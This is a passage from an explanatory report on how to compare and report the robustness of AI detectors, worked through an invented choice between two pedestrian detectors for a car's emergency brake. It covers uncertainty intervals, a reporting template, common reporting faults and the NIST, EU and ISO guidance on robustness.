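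If none of this is practical, the carmaker can choose on other grounds, such as price or ease of updating, but only among detectors whose plausible harms it could accept.

### Whether every gain is worth taking

In decision theory, any improvement in expected outcome is worth having, however small, and this argument is strong when the harm is death. In the example, even a third of a percentage point means a difference of 30 collisions a year if it applies to the 90,000 ordinary encounters.

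However, the argument supports any reduction in total harm, which a higher robustness score does not guarantee. Pedestrians die from late braking as well as from missed detections, so if every kind of collision were ten times as harmful, the break-even point between A and B would not change. The right choice, and the testing needed to find it, would only become more valuable.

The argument against pursuing small gains is that they take time and money that could reduce larger risks. Vickers and colleagues accept a version of this argument, because a simple comparison of benefits leaves out the effort of obtaining data and putting a model into use. For example, with B installed, a better warning that raised the drivers' rescue rate from 90% to 95% would prevent 35 collisions a year in degraded conditions alone, slightly more than switching to A would.

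Which argument applies depends on whether the carmaker has to choose between the two improvements. If A and B are both finished, cost the same and respond equally fast, the carmaker can install A and still add the warning, and should do both. If gaining A's three points would take another year from the team that could build the warning, the warning should come first. The second argument is therefore a strong reason not to spend a research budget on a benchmark score, but a weak reason to install the worse of two available models.

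### Why attacks need a separate decision

The expected-harm formula depends on how often each condition occurs, and past frequencies don't predict attacks. An attacker can also repeat whatever works. At the earlier success rates of 25% and 22% per attempt, an attacker who tries ten unrelated patterns has a 94% chance of finding one that works against the first model and a 92% chance against the second. The attacker then uses only that pattern, and the three-point difference offers no further protection.

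The harm then depends mainly on how often people use the pattern before the carmaker blocks it. Blocking it after 20 uses instead of 200 prevents 90% of the harm, while switching to the more robust model prevents about 3%.

The break-even shares for *VanillaBench* have the same weakness, because nobody can assume that attackers will keep to 7% or 16% of images. But lower clean accuracy does harm all the time, whether or not anyone attacks. If an attack-resistant detector entirely missed another 1% of the carmaker's 100,000 encounters, it would cause about 100 extra collisions a year. The carmaker should accept those collisions only for protection against a specific, credible attack that would otherwise do more harm than they would before it could be stopped.

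## Report the difference and its uncertainty

The carmaker's engineers know how little they can conclude from the three-point gap between detectors A and B, but the person who has to approve the brake may see only one line on a slide: "A is 3% more robust." A reader could take this to mean that A's score is three percentage points higher, which is correct; that A finds 3% more pedestrians, which is nearly correct (it finds 3.4% more); or that A has 3% fewer misses, which is badly wrong (it has 25% fewer). The line also omits what the detectors were tested against and how many clips the figure is based on.

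*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a robustness claim must specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes in the input. It compares two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One tested a kidney cancer model with six kinds of attack. The other trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies describe their results as robustness, but a model that passes one kind of test may fail the other.

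### A template for the comparison

The template below lists what a reader needs to check or reuse the comparison. The last column gives the entries for the invented brake, using the breakdown by weather and light assumed earlier. Engineers should keep the rows they can't fill and mark them "not measured", because it's useful to know what wasn't measured.

| Item | What to state | The carmaker's entry |
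|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the number estimates, and its unit | Share of frames in which the detector finds the pedestrian, A minus B, in percentage points |
| Population | The inputs to which the result should apply | Degraded frames like those the test car filmed, without snow |
| Sample | Number of inputs and of independent clusters | 1,000 frames from 50 clips |
| Counts | Results before rounding | A 910, B 880; only A right in 50 frames, only B in 20 |
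| Difference | Paired difference, interval and method | 3.0 points, 95% interval −1.2 to 7.2, clustered by clip with an assumed correlation of 0.3 |
| Conditions | Both scores in each condition, and its share of the test and of use | Noise 98% and 90%, blur 96% and 91%, fog 94% and 91%, night 76% and 80%; a quarter of the test each, share of use unknown |
| Operating threshold | The setting, and when and how someone chose it | Each supplier's own setting, fixed before the test |
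| False alarms | Rate on realistic inputs | Not measured, since every frame contains a pedestrian |
| Response time | Average and slowest, on the car's own computer | A takes 100 milliseconds longer; slowest frames not measured |
| Training runs | How many, how the supplier chose one, and whether it had seen the test | Neither supplier has said |
| Attacks | Threat model, settings, number of attempts, judge | Not tested |
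| Link to system failure | How errors lead to harm, with the assumptions | One detection in five frames triggers the brake; drivers prevent 90% of collisions |
| Decision margin | Largest acceptable loss, fixed in advance | One percentage point of wholly missed encounters, or ten collisions a year |

The operating threshold needs its own row because it alone can create a gap. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score and reports those above the threshold, so A may lead by three points only because its supplier chose a lower threshold and accepted more false alarms. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who tested detectors for missing people in drone images, set each detector's threshold on clean images and kept it fixed for all conditions. Retuning it for smoke or darkness would have produced best-case scores that a rescue team couldn't expect during a search.

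They also recommend reporting a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. In mild artificial darkness, one of their detectors went from finding 79% of people to finding none. Its mean average precision, which covers all thresholds, fell from 0.835 to 0.001, so changing the threshold would not have restored its performance.

The conditions row should describe severity in terms that another tester can reproduce. In the same study, the blur filter scaled with image size, so the strongest blur smeared each point over 100 pixels in one set of images and 16 pixels in another. Most of the people were a similar size in pixels in both sets, but one detector found 0.3% of the people in the first set and 48% in the second. A score for "severe blur" therefore means little unless the report also gives the sizes of the images and of the people in them.

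*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft, provides a common vocabulary for the attack row. It classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life cycle they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The terms may still change, since NIST (2026) is accepting comments until December 18. The row should also include how much effort the testers put into attacking each model.

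### Faults that recur in published results

There is little evidence on how often robustness results are reported with intervals. None of the 11 papers in Le and Cao's survey included them. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists missing statistical tests among the flaws that audits have found in widely used benchmarks for AI agents. Neither source gives a rate for safety reports. NIST's report on its pilot evaluation, ARIA 0.1, describes methods for capturing measurement uncertainty and carrying it through to the final score as still under development.

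If a report rounds two scores to 91% and 88%, the real gap could be anywhere from two to four points. Rounding matters more near 100%. Two detectors that both score "99%" may miss 0.5% and 1.5% of pedestrians, so one misses three times as many as the other. Publishing the counts behind each score avoids this problem.

Reporting only the best training run can also raise a score by a few points. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained one of their detectors three times with different seeds. In mild darkness, the three versions detected 18.4%, 20.0% and 23.4% of the people, so the best was almost three points above the average. On clean images, all three scored within two points of one another.

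An average over unlike conditions can hide much larger differences than the one it reports. At the strongest severity on one of the two datasets, the nine corruption scores in the same study average 37.2% for the detector Faster R-CNN and 35.9% for YOLOv11. The share of people Faster R-CNN found was 31 points higher than YOLOv11's in haze lit by fire and nine points lower in smoke, and neither detector found anybody in darkness. A buyer who saw only the 1.3-point gap between the averages might treat the two as interchangeable. Steunebrink likewise calls for benchmarks that produce diagnostic results as well as an overall mean.

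Failures left out of a report are harder for a reader to notice. Suppose 20 of B's 120 misses were frames on which its software crashed, and the supplier excluded them as invalid. B's score would rise to 880 out of 980, or 89.8%, and A's lead would shrink from 3.0 points to 1.2. The car still has no detection in those frames, so they belong in the count. A report on recall alone also omits false alarms. Under strong artificial glare, the share of people Faster R-CNN found fell from 88% to 63%, and its false alarms rose from 33 to 655.

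Even a published interval can be wrong. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that for their darkest images, where no detector found anybody, the bootstrap could only give an interval from 0% to 0%. With none of 1,097 people found, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% for the detection rate, if each person counts as an independent trial.

### Uncertainty that more data would not shrink

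The interval from −1.2 to 7.2 points describes the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of clips. If the engineers filmed four times as many clips of the same kind and the gap stayed at three points, the interval would narrow to 0.9 to 5.1 points. But no number of similar clips would show how much of their customers' driving happens at night, whether scattered misses matter to the tracker, or which attack somebody will try.

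Laboratories that measure physical quantities also face both kinds of uncertainty. NIST's *Reporting Uncertainty* asks them to list every component and to separate those evaluated by statistics from those evaluated by other means. The laboratory then combines them all into a single figure. A single figure works well for a thermometer whose calibration may be off by a few hundredths of a degree in either direction, but badly when the second kind of uncertainty determines which option is better.

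The night-driving example shows why. A leads by 3.0 points if the four conditions are equally common in use, while B leads by 1.4 if 70% of degraded encounters happen at night. Suppose an analyst considers the two mixes equally likely and, for simplicity, gives both estimates the same standard error of 2.15 points. The combined estimate is a lead of 0.8 points for A, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2.15^2+2.2^2}\approx 3.1,$$

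where 2.2 is half the distance between the two estimates. The resulting interval, from about −5.2 to 6.8, suggests that the engineers know almost nothing and should film more. Yet four times as many clips would narrow it by only a fifth. The interval hides the useful finding, which is that the choice depends on how much people drive at night, and the carmaker could learn that from trip records without filming anything.

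For each scenario, the table below shows how many collisions A would prevent compared with B in the invented fleet, which has 10,000 degraded encounters a year. Negative numbers mean that A would cause more collisions. The table counts all collisions as equally harmful.

| How the misses fall, and the tracker's rule | Before counting A's delay | If the delay causes 10 collisions | If the delay causes 40 |
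|---|---|---|---|
| B misses more whole encounters, one detection needed | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Extra misses are scattered, one detection needed | 0 | −10 | −40 |
| Extra misses are scattered, three in a row needed | 40 | 30 | 0 |

Each scenario should come with the evidence that would rule it out. The engineers can look up the tracker's rule in an afternoon. They can measure the delay's effect using a test track and recorded distances and speeds. To find out whether B misses whole encounters, they need data from several hundred new encounters.

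Sometimes nobody can list the scenarios, but the engineers can still calculate bounds. Suppose a share $s$ of degraded encounters happens in a condition the test left out, and A leads by $d$ in the rest. At worst A misses every pedestrian in the untested condition and B finds them all, and at best the reverse happens, so

$$(1-s)\,d-s\;\le\;\text{A's overall lead}\;\le\;(1-s)\,d+s.$$

If $d$ is three points and a tenth of encounters are in snow, A's overall lead is between −7.3 and 12.7 points, before accounting for sampling error. If the engineers assume that neither detector leads by more than 20 points in snow, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 4.7 points. The reader can then see that the conclusion that A leads depends on this assumption, because the data alone don't establish which detector is better overall.

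The report should also show the uncertainty in attack results. It should give lower and upper bounds where a verifier can supply proofs, and otherwise a separate result for each credible attack.

A list of scenarios alone doesn't tell the decision-maker which system to choose, because expected harm requires probabilities. People who receive no probabilities will supply their own, perhaps worse ones. The engineers can add probabilities as a last, visible step, such as the even chances that the previous section assigned to two of the scenarios. They can also report the probability at which the choice would change. If one detection triggers the brake and the delay causes ten collisions, A is the better choice as long as the chance that B misses more whole encounters is above one in three. An approver who disagrees with the engineers' 50% can still use that threshold.

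### Two versions of the same finding

For other engineers, the carmaker could replace "A is 3% more robust" with the following statement.

On 1,000 degraded frames from 50 clips, A detected the pedestrian in 910 and B in 880. The paired difference is 3.0 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 7.2, clustered by clip, assuming a correlation of 0.3 within clips). This result applies to these two trained models, at thresholds fixed before the test, in conditions like those we filmed. A led in noise, blur and fog but trailed by four percentage points at night. B would lead overall if night made up more than about 55% of degraded encounters. We did not test snow, false alarms or attacks, and we don't know how many versions each supplier trained. If one detection in five frames triggers the brake, A misses about 4% of degraded encounters. B also misses about 4% if its extra missed frames are scattered,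 but 7% if they fill whole encounters. A responds 100 milliseconds later than B, which adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. We have too few encounters to tell whether B is within our margin of one percentage point.

The person who approves the brake needs the consequences for the fleet and the assumptions that could reverse the choice.

> You are choosing between two pedestrian detectors for the emergency brake. A finds pedestrians somewhat more often in poor visibility, and B responds a tenth of a second sooner. With B, we expect between 40 and 70 collisions a year in poor visibility. Our best estimate is that A would reduce the yearly total by about five. A could instead lead to 20 fewer collisions or ten more, depending on whether B overlooks some pedestrians completely or only for an instant, and we consider both equally likely. We have assumed that A's slower response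 causes ten collisions a year, but we haven't measured this. If it causes more than 15, B is the better choice. We have not tested either detector in snow or against deliberate attacks. If you have to decide today, we recommend A. Further tests could show which kind of miss B makes, and acting on the answer could prevent up to five more collisions a year on average.

The approver's version gives a range in collisions instead of the interval for the frame scores. That range covers only the two scenarios and would be wider if it included sampling error. The recommendation is also conditional on the assumed delay, so the approver can ask for a track test before signing.

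### What official documents ask for

The US guidance that deals most directly with uncertainty is NIST AI 800-2, on benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as a first public draft of voluntary practices, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises evaluators not to generalise results beyond what the benchmark covers. These recommendations would also improve a report on pedestrian detectors, although the draft wasn't written for them.

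The draft acknowledges that an interval may not account for changes in prompt wording or the test environment, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models and recommends also reporting worst-case outcomes, the severity of failures and the variation between repeated runs of the same task. Two models with the same accuracy may differ in this variation. A buyer can keep a model away from tasks it always fails, but that restriction won't help if the model fails on different tasks each time.

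Other guidance offers little help with interpreting a small gap. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, represents a common position of evaluators from ten members, including the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. It tells evaluators to check that a benchmark has enough items to detect the differences they care about, but its scope excludes interpreting results and adversarial testing. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, describes a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals. Its comment period ended in October.

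The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Tamponi and colleagues found that the article provides no metrics or acceptability thresholds, and that the Act leaves these to technical standards. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law, so those standards could in practice determine what counts as robust. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but their own safety laws are supposed to take its requirements into account.

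The standards were general and had missed their original April 2025 deadline when Tamponi and colleagues reviewed them that year. The standards bodies expected to finish in early 2026. The main international series on the robustness of neural networks is ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, the only part the EU had adopted, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. It describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do. Part 2 covers formal proofs. A planned Part 3 is expected to cover attacks and changes in the input data, but Tamponi and colleagues doubted that one document could be detailed enough for every use. A supplier that claims to follow one of these standards should state the part, version and date.

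One proposal is to keep general standards for shared terms and add specific ones for each field, with a public collection of tests that experts can update. The European Commission's research centre prefers a small number of general requirements, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. Fewer standards are easier to maintain, but a general standard can't set a limit on how large a drop in performance is tolerable. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this limit should be stricter where the risk is higher, as in clinical decisions. The two medical studies they compare would need different tests whatever the limit.

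Established safety engineering has stricter numerical requirements, but they apply to whole systems. The Princeton comment cites standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 21448 for cars, and notes that aircraft systems have to meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of failure. A developer has to work out from such a target how often the model may fail, as Pai did for the taxiing aircraft. The planned US rule on pedestrian braking also tests whether the whole car brakes in time. A robustness score alone can't show that a system meets such a requirement, so the manufacturer has to supply the missing steps in the template's row on the link to system failure.

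NIST is also drafting a standard form for describing AI models to the public. The July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), makes robustness results and confidence intervals optional, so a supplier could leave both blank and still conform. But the draft lets anyone write a stricter version for a particular use, called a profile, which can add fields and make optional ones compulsory. The carmaker could write a profile that requires every row of its template and make conformity a condition of purchase. Both suppliers would then have to disclose how many training runs they made.
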